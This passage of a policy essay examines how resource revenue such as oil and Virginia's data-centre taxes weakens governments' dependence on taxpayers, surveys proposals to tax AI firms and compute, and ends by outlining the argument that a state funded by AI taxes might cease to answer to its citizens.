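Kuwait was an unusually clear case of the bargain before oil. Around 1910 its ruler, Mubarak, raised taxes on the pearl trade to pay for fighting in the desert. Several of the richest pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain and took their business with them. Mubarak cancelled the taxes and asked them to come back. In 1938 merchants helped set up an elected council that tried to control a later ruler's income, but he dissolved it within a year.

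Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. The merchants stayed rich, largely through state contracts and protected businesses, but Kuwait's ruler no longer had to follow them to Bahrain to bring them back. By 1995 fuel exports were worth 46% of Kuwait's GDP, and Kuwaitis still pay no personal income tax.

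Kuwaitis nevertheless had the most assertive parliament in the Gulf for much of the time after 1963. Members could question ministers and force them out, and they pressed for higher public salaries and for the state to pay off citizens' debts. In 2011, protests and pressure from members led the prime minister to resign. This counts against the simplest form of the theory, in which people who pay no tax make no demands on the state.

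Kuwaitis could vote, demonstrate and strike, but they could not make the government short of money by withholding tax. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. A seventeenth-century European king who did this risked losing the next year's taxes, but the emir's oil income did not depend on parliament's consent.

Oil workers are an exception because they can cut off the state's revenue by stopping production. In April 2016, a three-day strike over pay by thousands of oil workers in Kuwait briefly cut the country's output by more than half. In Iran, the country for which Mahdavy developed the idea of the rentier state, oil strikes in late 1978 cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a fraction of that, and the shah fled in January 1979. An oil industry, like a data centre, employs few people, but they can have more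 power over the state's revenue than millions of taxpayers elsewhere. A small workforce is also easier to watch, pay well or replace with foreigners.

### Norway

Norway had a constitution from 1814, a government answerable to parliament from 1884 and votes for women from 1913. It found its first large oil field in 1969. By then its tax office reached every wage earner, and its parties were used to arguing about the budget.

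Norway has kept taxing its citizens despite its oil revenue. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns much of the industry itself. Since 1996 it has put its surplus oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and under a rule adopted in 2001 governments should spend only the fund's expected return, now put at 3% a year. In recent years this spending has covered between a fifth and a quarter of the budget, and Norwegians still pay for most of the rest.

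Norwegian employers withhold income tax, so a Norwegian in a dispute with the state could hold back little more tax than a Kuwaiti could. Norwegians can instead vote out a government that misuses the oil money. Paying taxes may also make them watch the government more closely, but this effect is hard to separate from the habits of a democracy that was already old when Norway began producing oil.

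Norway was also fairly rich, which may matter as much. Ross estimated the effect of discovering oil worth $10 billion a year on a country of 20 million people. If its income had been $800 a head, the country would lose 0.93 points on the ten-point democracy scale within five years. At $8,000 a head, it would lose only 0.16. Norway also never depended on oil nearly as much as Kuwait did. Norway's fuel exports were 13% of its GDP in 1995.

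### Alaska

Alaska's legislature abolished the state income tax in 1980, after oil had begun flowing through a pipeline from the Arctic coast. Alaska has no state sales tax either, although residents still pay federal taxes and many pay local ones.

Four years earlier, voters had approved a constitutional amendment that put part of the oil revenue into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The first was $1,000. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could spend some of the earnings on public services, and 83% said no.

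When oil prices fell, Alaska Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which reduced it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend, like other spending, needed the legislature's approval each year and was subject to the governor's veto. Walker dropped his struggling re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised much larger dividends. Lawmakers have argued about the amount every year since. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

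Alaskans therefore watch their government's money closely without paying a state income tax. A $1,000 cut in the dividend costs a family of four $4,000, as much as a new $4,000 tax would. But the family cannot refuse the cut as it could refuse a tax, because the state just sends a smaller payment. A dividend also draws attention to one line of the budget. In 2019 Dunleavy tried to pay for a larger dividend with deep cuts to the state university and other services, and opponents gathered tens of thousands of signatures for a recall vote that never took place.

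### What was there before the oil

Alaskans could fight over the dividend in court and at elections because the state had courts and elections before the pipeline. Similarly, Prichard and colleagues find that, across countries, high non-tax revenue made autocracies much less likely to become democracies but had no statistically significant effect on countries that were already democratic.

Even so, an established democracy can be at risk. In the same paper's estimates, a democracy that gets 90% of its revenue from ordinary taxes has less than a 1% chance of becoming an autocracy in a given year. At 20%, the chance is about 7%, although this figure is very uncertain because few such countries exist. The danger seems greatest where a government has a lot of oil money and has also let its tax system weaken.

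Earlier history appears to matter even more in Ross's figures. Being on the Arabian Peninsula lowered a country's score by 3.7 points out of 10, apart from any effect of oil, income or religion. Once Ross allowed for this, the effect of oil shrank by about 60%, though it remained significant. Oil and location on the peninsula are too closely correlated for statistics to fully separate their effects. But much of oil's apparent effect in the Gulf may come from ruling families who held power before drilling began and whom Britain protected.

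Oil revenue mostly helps rulers who already answer to nobody stay that way. The evidence for this is fairly strong since about 1980, a period in which governments took most of the oil profits. There is much less evidence that oil revenue has this effect by sparing people taxes, or that it can undo a working democracy on its own.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democracies. They add that oil income arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades. Venezuelans had elected their governments since 1958, and parties used oil money to keep business and unions content. That arrangement broke down when oil prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and took control of the state oil company after a strike there in 2002 and 2003. He used its income to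 build a government that voters found increasingly hard to remove.

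## Virginia's data-centre counties

Like Norway, Loudoun County in Virginia was a democracy with a working tax office before its windfall. The county lies in the suburbs of Washington, D.C., where internet companies began to gather along a fibre-optic backbone in the 1990s. It now has over 250 data centres, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). Taxes on the buildings and their computers supply more than a third of the county's income. Several national proposals would tax computing on a much larger scale, but few other governments already depend on such taxes as much as Loudoun does.

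### Two taxes on one data centre

Loudoun levies two main taxes on data centres. The real property tax, which homeowners also pay, is $0.805 a year per $100 of the assessed value of land and buildings. The general personal property tax on business equipment, including servers, is $4.15 per $100. The annual tax is therefore $805,000 on a building assessed at $100 million and $4.15 million on servers assessed at the same amount.

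Most of the county's tax revenue from data centres comes from the servers. The buildings were worth $41 billion at the start of 2025, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*, and would owe about $330 million at the homeowners' rate. Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* that the taxes on buildings and equipment together should raise $1.3 billion this year. Even allowing for new construction since 2025, well over half of that must come from equipment.

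The table shows how fast the revenue has grown in Loudoun and in Prince William County, its neighbour to the south. Each Virginia fiscal year begins in July of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Loudoun | Prince William |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $195 million (all business computer equipment) | No figure |
| 2020 | No figure | About $52 million |
| 2023 | $576 million (data-centre equipment only, budgeted) | No figure |
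| 2025 | No figure | $294 million (preliminary) |
| 2027 | $1.3 billion (projected) | $550 million (projected) |

The early Loudoun figures come from Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019) and WUSA9. Prince William's 2025 figure comes from the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025).

Loudoun's budget proposal for 2026 attributed 38% of general fund revenue to data centres. They occupied less than 3% of the county's land, according to Rizer (2025), who runs its economic development office. *FY 2027 Budget*, an analysis by the local group Loudoun Coalition, attributes 45% of local taxes in 2027 and 69% of the increase in those taxes to data centres. The 45% and 38% figures are not directly comparable because the general fund also contains money that does not come from local taxes.

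### Lower rates for homeowners

Loudoun used much of the money to tax its residents less. The real property rate fell 37%, from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in 2026. Bills did not fall nearly as far, because home values rose. Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate* reports that the board of supervisors, the county's elected governing body, kept the rate unchanged for 2027, and the average homeowner's bill still rose by about $141. The board cut the tax on cars to offset the increase.

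Homeowners would struggle to replace the data centres' taxes. In the 2026 proposal, one cent on the real property rate raised $17.3 million, or about $13 million without the data centres' own buildings. At the lower figure, replacing $1.3 billion would add a dollar to the rate and raise the average bill from about $6,300 to about $14,000. Nobody proposes this, but it gives an idea of the increase supervisors might have to justify to voters if the money disappeared.

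Prince William County depends less on data centres, but its dependence grew faster. It expected $549.7 million from them in fiscal 2027, about 28% of its general revenues, according to its *Proposed FY2027 Budget Top Ten Questions* (2026). The county gives 57.23% of general revenues to its schools under a standing agreement, so data centres in effect supply about $315 million of the school budget.

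Prince William had courted the industry with a low equipment tax, listed at $1.25 per $100 in the county's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022). The rate was $3.70 by fiscal 2025, and the board then raised it to $4.15 and, in April 2026, to $4.50. The same budget cut the homeowners' rate from $0.906 to $0.865, which took $56 off the average bill, according to the county's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. In Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, the supervisor who proposed the higher equipment rate described it as moving the burden "off of residents and onto data centers". Politicians have an obvious reason to do this because companies can't vote in county elections.

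### The Digital Gateway

Residents paid lower tax rates, but they still objected to the data centres' use of power and water and to living next to them, and they fought new sites at elections, in hearings and in court. This contradicts a simple application of rentier state theory, which predicts that residents who pay lower tax rates will make fewer demands. The theory also predicts that supervisors will have less reason to listen to them.

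The largest fight was over Prince William's Digital Gateway, a plan for 22 million square feet of data centres beside the Manassas battlefield. The plan began in late 2020 with local landowners who wanted to sell to developers, so residents were on both sides. Supporters expected hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue. Opponents objected to losing open land and to the substations and transmission lines the site would need.

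In June 2023 Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the project, beat the board's chair in a Democratic primary. Republicans on the board then proposed to postpone most land-use votes between the November election and January, when the new board would take office. The Democratic majority voted this down 5 to 3, as Massimo (2023) reports in *Prince William County Board Defeats Measure to Pause Land-Use Projects*. In December, after a hearing of about 27 hours, the outgoing board approved the rezonings the developers needed.

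A homeowners' association, a battlefield charity and individual residents sued. According to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026), a county judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and Virginia's Court of Appeals unanimously agreed in March 2026. The new board and Compass, one of the two developers, dropped out of the appeals in April. QTS, the other developer, withdrew its appeal in July.

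The residents won because the county had not given proper public notice of the rezonings. The courts did not give nearby residents a veto, and a board that wanted the project could have advertised it correctly and voted again, but Prince William's new board chose not to. The change to the county's long-term plan that first opened the area to data centres still stands, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

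### Both boards change course

During 2026 both counties turned against new data centres, even though they depended on the industry more than ever. In July Prince William's board voted 8 to 0 against a campus of nearly 2,000 acres near the Loudoun border. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* calls the outcome rare. In September the board unanimously ended automatic approvals, Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. Until then developers could build in some zones "by right", without a vote by the supervisors.

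Loudoun ended by-right approval in 2025 but exempted 23 projects that developers had begun planning. In September 2026, two supervisors tried to bring those projects under the new rules. The board postponed the vote because members feared lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

A full pause carried the same risk. In July the county attorney, Leo Rogers, had warned the board that Virginia law allows such pauses only in narrow circumstances, such as a water shortage. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a note by the law firm Venable, also reports his view that a pause probably could not cover applications that county staff approve without a board vote.

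The supervisors approved the pause on new applications on 17 November, but reports differ on its length. Yurrita (2026) gives ten months in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, while Cornfield (2026) gives twelve in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* and adds that the pause includes electrical substations. Key (2026) reports in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* that by 4 December two companies had sued the county over earlier refusals, one of which involved a substation.

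Some developers withdrew without a final ruling. In October, Amazon dropped its plans to build data centres on a former university campus in Ashburn. Residents and elected officials had been fighting the plans (Alnwick 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

Residents therefore kept a good deal of influence over where data centres go, through votes and lawsuits. But the boards have not yet had to give up much revenue to do what residents want, because existing data centres still owe tax and many approved ones are unfinished. Prince William estimated that it had 563 megawatts of capacity under construction at the end of 2025. Residents' influence will face a harder test if revenue falls and a board has to choose between approving a new site and raising taxes on homes.

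### Residents who would rather pay more

Some residents would accept the higher tax. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher on a fixed income, offered at a county open house to pay up to $1,500 more a year if that would stop the data centres. For an average home, that equals a rate increase of about 19 cents. If every owner except the data centres paid the same increase, the county would gain about $250 million, a fifth of what data centres bring in. This could not replace the data centres' revenue, but it could cover a gradual decline for some years.

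The Loudoun Coalition has a more detailed plan. It expects the building boom to end, so it wants the county to keep its dependence on data-centre revenue from rising and return to "home-owner led revenue growth". By its figures, spending by county departments grew an average of 8% a year between 2018 and 2022 and 10% a year between 2023 and 2027. Supervisors could afford this without raising homeowners' tax rate. If the revenue stopped growing, the county would still have to pay for the new staff and services.

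The group therefore proposes lower targets for spending growth each year. It would put "excess" data-centre revenue into roads and schools that the county would otherwise borrow to build, so that a future board would owe less if the money ran short. It opposes both using the revenue to subsidise homeowners' property tax and cutting taxes for data centres.

This argument resembles the Conservative case for the poll tax, that people watch spending more closely when they pay for it. But Loudoun's homeowners already pay a substantial bill based on the value of their homes, and the group wants them to bear more of any increase. It is uncertain whether this would make voters more watchful. Residents watched their supervisors closely on zoning even while the tax rate was falling.

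### Depreciation and relocation

Servers lose value quickly, so a county keeps its revenue from taxing them only if companies keep buying new ones. Suppose a county assesses servers at 50% of their cost in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10% from the fifth year. A data centre has servers that cost $100 million, bought in equal amounts over the past five years. The county assesses them at $30 million and, at Loudoun's rate, collects $1.245 million. If the owner buys no replacements for a year, the assessment falls to $22 million and the tax to $913,000, a drop of more than a quarter, even though every server is still running.

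Something like this has happened on a smaller scale in Loudoun, which overestimated its revenue one year because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to problems with the electricity grid. The following year it underestimated its revenue. Datacenter Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* describes these errors as the background to a reserve the board created in 2023. The target was a tenth of annual data-centre revenue, and the 2026 proposal would have brought the reserve to about $128 million. A year without any upgrades, as in the example, would cost the county more than that.

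County staff had earlier expressed concern about "over-reliance" on this one source of revenue, according to an article from about 2021 reposted by NetChoice, a technology trade group. They suggested lowering the equipment rate or spending more of the money on one-off projects. Loudoun has since lowered the rate only from $4.20 to $4.15, and its dependence has grown.

Companies can also put their next servers somewhere else. In Bates and Lien's theory, governments concede more to people who can move their wealth. A data-centre building cannot move, but an owner who replaces servers every few years can leave fairly cheaply by putting the new ones in another state. So far there is little sign of this in Prince William. The tax rate on equipment is now more than three times its old level of $1.25, yet receipts from all business equipment should rise from $86 million in fiscal 2023 to $335 million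 in 2027, according to the county's *FY2027 Budget*. Demand for data centres exceeded supply in those years, so the companies may have had no better place to go. The county expects receipts to grow much more slowly from 2028 to 2031, by 2 to 4% a year.

### The state's power over the counties

Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from its sales tax, which costs the state nearly $2 billion a year. Staff of the state's legislative audit commission calculate that the exemption returns 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). That figure excludes county property taxes. The state therefore bears most of the cost of attracting data centres, while Loudoun and Prince William collect much of the benefit.

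In 2026 Democrats in the state senate tried to end the exemption. Governor Abigail Spanberger and Democrats in the lower house wanted to keep or reform it, and the dispute contributed to a budget deadlock. Ending the exemption could push new equipment to other states and shrink the counties' tax base. In its *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*, Loudoun's Democratic committee nevertheless supported the senate, arguing that the state had better uses for the money.

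Under a doctrine called Dillon's Rule, Virginia's counties have only the powers that the state gives them, so they can levy only the taxes that state law allows. If the state legislature capped the tax rate on data-centre equipment, Loudoun County could lose hundreds of millions of dollars even if no company left. The state also decides where high-voltage lines run, even if local supervisors object to the route.

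These limits make a county a poor model of a rentier state. Loudoun cannot print money to cover a shortfall the way Myanmar's generals did, and it has no army to use against people who object. Its supervisors cannot suspend elections the way Kuwait's emir did, and their seats are all up for election in 2027. The county also still depends on homeowners, drivers and other businesses, who pay more than half of its local taxes.

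## Taxes on AI firms and compute: proposals and sums

National governments depend far less on tax revenue from AI than Loudoun County does. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, Vanderbilt University, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make losses, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

The companies that sell chips and cloud services to AI firms make large profits but pay little tax on them. Ramzanali cites the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, which found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The institute puts Amazon's effective tax rate at 1.4% and Alphabet's at 7.9%, compared with a standard rate of 21%.

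One of these breaks lets a company deduct the full cost of its servers in the year it buys them. A company that earns $100 billion before this deduction and spends $90 billion on servers pays 21% of the remaining $10 billion, or $2.1 billion. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would owe $17.2 billion in the first year. The company only postpones much of the tax, because it cannot deduct the same servers again, but it can keep postponing it by buying more servers every year. These deductions are one likely reason that federal corporate income tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, a drop reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

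### Who would send the money

Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes, some of which governments already levy, and groups them by who would pay.

| Who would pay | Number of taxes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operators, owners and investors; cloud providers | 10 | Property tax, electricity tax, water fee |
| Data-centre operators; chip importers and exporters | 2 | Tax on computer equipment, tariff on AI chips |
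| AI model makers, platforms and data brokers | 3 | Tax on collecting personal data |
| AI companies and businesses that use AI | 10 | Token tax, tax on AI revenue, windfall profits tax |
| Employers | 4 | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs | 5 | Value-added tax, corporate income tax, wealth tax |

Companies would send in the money for nearly all of these. By a rough count, individuals, most of them rich, would normally send it in themselves for only three of the 34: higher capital gains taxes, taxes on wealth and inheritance, and the extra tax from ending a break for investors in small companies.

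Several members of Congress would start by taxing data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year nationwide, about a third more than Loudoun alone expects from its data centres this year.

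Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner would both stop data-centre companies from deducting the full cost of equipment at once. Wyden would also tax the operators' gross receipts. Warner would use the money to help workers through the changes that AI brings. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), ties the funding to infrastructure to avoid taxing AI use directly. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

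### The token tax bill

On 6 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies partly by the token. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and business customers usually pay by the token too.

According to a summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would pay a yearly tax of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of what it received for AI services (including some dealings with affiliated companies), whichever is larger. Casar told the newsletter DealBook, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that using both measures would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

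At these rates, the token tax would usually be a tax on revenue. A company with $10 billion in AI sales would owe $300 million on them. The token calculation would give a higher figure only if the company processed more than $15 billion worth of tokens, which might happen if it gave away a lot of free use.

The 2% and 3% rates would apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5%. Above that, the rates would rise, so the tax would bring in more just when revenue from taxes on wages was falling. The government would spend the money on grants for jobs in child care, housing, infrastructure and other fields. Casar also argues, in an article quoted by Common Dreams, that the tax would raise money even if layoffs came before AI companies made a profit, which an ordinary corporate tax would not.

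The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that uses one to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). This could be hard to enforce, because if a firm stops replacing people who leave, the tax office would have to work out whether the model was the reason.

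### Checking the number of tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax collected at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, the seller would owe 10 cents on every dollar of tokens sold. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries with no AI companies or data centres would also receive some.

An AI company could understate the number of tokens in several ways. Most text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way. Models that reason before answering also produce tokens that the customer never sees, and the company could secretly use a cheaper model than the one it reports. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud company that runs the model check the count:

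1. The cloud company compares the AI company's figures with its own records of use.
2. If it cannot confirm the count, it applies a standard rate based on average use for that type of model. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors get access to the inner workings of the model.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably, so an audit would currently have to go straight to the third. AI companies are likely to resist that step because it could expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules when the cloud company is also the AI company, as at Google, but the tax office would then lose its independent check. Businesses could also avoid the cloud by running open models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find these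 businesses.

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill. The tax office could then check payments, as it does for other sales taxes, and business customers' accounts would give it a second record of each sale. The office would need to count tokens mainly for a fixed charge per token, or for free and flat-rate services, whose price is a poor measure of use.

The same distinction weakens one of the paper's arguments against taxing calculations rather than tokens. If a company finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, a tax on calculations raises half as much. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would still raise the same amount. That is true if the charge per token is fixed, but if the company also halved its price, a 10% tax on that price would raise half as much too.

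### Objections to a special tax

Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on AI can slow its use or raise a lot of money, but can't easily do both, because a tax high enough to discourage AI use leaves less to tax. They would rather tax income from capital more heavily across the economy, since much of the gain from AI will probably go to its owners. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, also opposes a special excise tax but prefers a general shift towards taxing consumption.

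Gordon and Patel also question whether AI will leave the government short of money. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario. It lowers projected federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP, though debt still rises from 101% of GDP now to about 126% in the best case. The improvement is largest when AI puts people out of work and the gains go to the rich, because total income grows enough to make up for the lower taxes on capital. The study is a serious challenge to the fear that the tax base will collapse, but its harshest scenario, in which millions of people lose their jobs, is far short of an economy with almost no paid work.

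Economists and politicians disagree most sharply about taxing businesses' use of AI. According to a New York Times extract on TaxProf Blog, economists usually advise taxing someone who has ChatGPT write a love letter but not someone who uses it for an advertising campaign. Taxing the business use would discourage a productive use of AI, and the government can tax the resulting profits instead.

Bill Gates and others want to tax business use because that is where AI replaces workers, according to OnLabor. An American firm can deduct both wages and AI bills from its profits, but on a $100,000 salary it also owes $7,650 in payroll tax. Casar's starting rate of 3% would add $3,000 to a $100,000 AI bill, which is less than half of that payroll tax. Exempting business use would leave the full $7,650 difference in place and could also remove much of the revenue.

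Companies may also move. Tax Foundation analysts quoted by Leddy say that ending the equipment deduction could drive data-centre investment overseas. A token tax based on where customers live avoids this problem, but it could provoke retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and Irwin and colleagues think smaller countries would need to act together.

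### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Most of these proposals assume that people still earn wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments could tax if AI did nearly all valuable work. In the first stage they consider, labour loses most of its economic importance but people are still the main consumers. In the second, AI systems also absorb a growing share of output. In *Future tax policy*, a shorter article on the same research, Korinek discloses an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

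Their model gives a ceiling on what a government can raise from wages. Owners of capital receive a share α of all income, and workers receive the rest, 1 − α. Raising the tax rate brings in more from each dollar of wages but also leads people to work less. The elasticity ε measures how much less. If ε is 0.5, a 10% fall in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. Then:

highest labour tax revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

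Irwin and colleagues reproduce this formula correctly but omit the conditions that the capital stock and the consumption tax stay fixed. Korinek and Lockwood give no value for ε, so the table uses 0.5 as an illustration. The last row shows what it would take to keep raising the present amount from labour. Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, reports that last year's deficit was 6.2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Three-quarters of the $5.4 trillion in federal revenue is therefore about 12.6% of GDP.

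| | Capital share 0.4 | Capital share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage tax rate that raises the most | 77% | 91% |
| Highest revenue, as a share of output | 46% | 18% |
| Output lost at that rate because people work less | 36% | 21% |
| Wage tax rate needed to raise 12.6% of output | 21% | 63% |

With ε at 1, the ceilings fall to 37.5% and 17%. No government would want to approach them, since it would be taking a large share of an economy that its own tax had shrunk. The last row shows the problem better. When capital's share rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the share going to wages falls to a third of what it was, so the government has to triple the tax rate to collect the same share of output.

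Labour taxes could still bring in as many dollars as before if AI made the economy much larger. In an economy three times the size, a fifth of output is worth as much as three-fifths is now. But public spending would probably grow too, especially if many people had lost their jobs.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption in the first stage. Suppose a tax adds 25% to all prices. A worker who earns $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax, just as if a wage tax had taken $20. A shareholder who spends $100 of old savings can also buy only $80 worth, although a wage tax would have taken nothing. The tax therefore still raises money when few people earn wages. It also does not penalise saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a rate of 37.5% could replace all American taxes, including state and local ones.

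A token tax on personal use fits this plan, but a compute tax mostly does not, because it makes productive equipment more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the ordinary return on capital in the first stage only if evasion or administrative costs kept consumption taxes too low. They much prefer taxing profits beyond what investors need to justify an investment, such as monopoly profits, because the investment would go ahead anyway. They also accept that a tax on automation can steer companies towards technology that helps workers, but not once labour has lost most of its value.

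In the second stage, even a consumption tax misses most of the economy. AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want to buy, hold the capital and reinvest most of what it produces. The government then has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow for later.

In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If AI capital worth $100 grows to $120 in a year, the government takes $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to keep growing. If people are less willing to put off consumption in return for growth, the best rate in the same example is about 11%.

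The model leaves out enforcement, which might be the hardest part for a real government. In the model, the government taxes an AI system that owns all the capital in the economy, and the system cannot hide the capital, move it abroad or refuse to pay.

### What the taxes would raise

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November, and OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to The Next Web. At that rate, the two companies would take in about $108 billion a year. A 10% tax on this revenue would raise about $11 billion a year, or 0.2% of federal receipts. Casar's 3% tax would raise about $3.2 billion from the two companies, and more from other AI firms.

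Taking back the $75 billion in tax breaks that went to the five big technology companies would raise about seven times as much as the 10% tax, but that is only 1.4% of federal receipts.

Replacing the taxes that people now pay on their incomes would take about $4.7 trillion a year. According to the U.S. Treasury, individual income tax and social insurance taxes brought in $3,892 billion of the $4,485 billion that the federal government received in the first ten months of fiscal 2026. That is 87%, higher than the three-quarters that comes from taxes on labour alone, because the income tax also covers investment income.

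| Tax rate on AI profits | Profits needed to raise $4.7 trillion | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, the federal corporate rate | $22 trillion | 70% |
| 50% | $9.4 trillion | 29% |
| 78%, Norway's rate on oil profits | $6.0 trillion | 19% |

Even at Norway's rate, AI profits would have to be more than fifty times the two labs' current revenue, though they could come from chipmakers, cloud companies and firms that use AI as well as from the labs. With a 4% yearly tax on AI capital, as in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, the capital would have to be worth nearly $120 trillion.

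These sums could soon be out of date. Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, though its growth had slowed. But revenue is not profit, and competition could lower prices, which would pass much of the benefit of AI to customers.

### Which states could live on AI taxes

No national government could replace its main taxes with taxes on AI today. The AI industry would have to grow least for a small state to do so. A state with a million people and public spending of $10,000 per person needs $10 billion a year, slightly less than the 10% tax on Anthropic and OpenAI would raise. Divided equally among Americans, the revenue from that tax would be about $32 each.

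A small state can tax only the servers it hosts, the profits that companies report there and the sales to its own residents. Ireland already gets about 17% of its tax from ten companies, so a state can depend heavily on a few firms. To fund itself mainly from AI taxes, a small state would need to offer something companies could not easily find elsewhere, such as plentiful cheap electricity. Otherwise they could put their next servers in another country or report their profits there.

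Countries that mainly buy AI from abroad could raise much less from taxing it. If their people and businesses spent a tenth of GDP on AI, a 10% token tax would raise 1% of GDP. That would be useful, but most governments spend many times as much.

The main condition for the United States, which has the largest AI companies, is a large rise in capital's share of income. If that share reached 80%, a 21% tax on all capital income would raise about 17% of GDP, roughly what the federal government now collects in all taxes. The actual figure would be lower because some of that income only replaces worn-out equipment. The government would also have to collect the full rate, since at the effective rates Amazon and Alphabet pay, the tax would raise only 1% to 6% of GDP.

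A government could own part of AI companies instead of taxing them. Korinek and Lockwood favour buying shares early through a public fund, since the shares would be worth most if AI transformed the economy and wage taxes dwindled. Norway and Alaska built such funds while their oil money was coming in. But the leading AI labs have no profits to share yet, so even the 50% stake Sanders proposes would give the government little to spend unless it sold some of the shares.

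## What refusal could do to a state funded by AI

A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI firms would lose little if its citizens stopped paying. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare such a state to an oil state: once its income no longer comes from people's work, it has less reason to educate them, protect them or listen to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their governments in this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Applied to tax refusal, the argument runs:

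1. Governments have shared power with their people largely because they needed people's taxes, work and military service.
2. AI will do most of the work, so most taxable income will go to AI firms and the owners of AI.
3. A government that lives on taxes from those firms loses little money when citizens refuse to pay.
4. AI will also do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the government will not need their cooperation either.
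5. Votes and legal rights may survive on paper, but they will not hold for long against a government that can do without the people who have them.
6. Mass tax refusal will therefore no longer force a government to change course.

### Governments' need for their people

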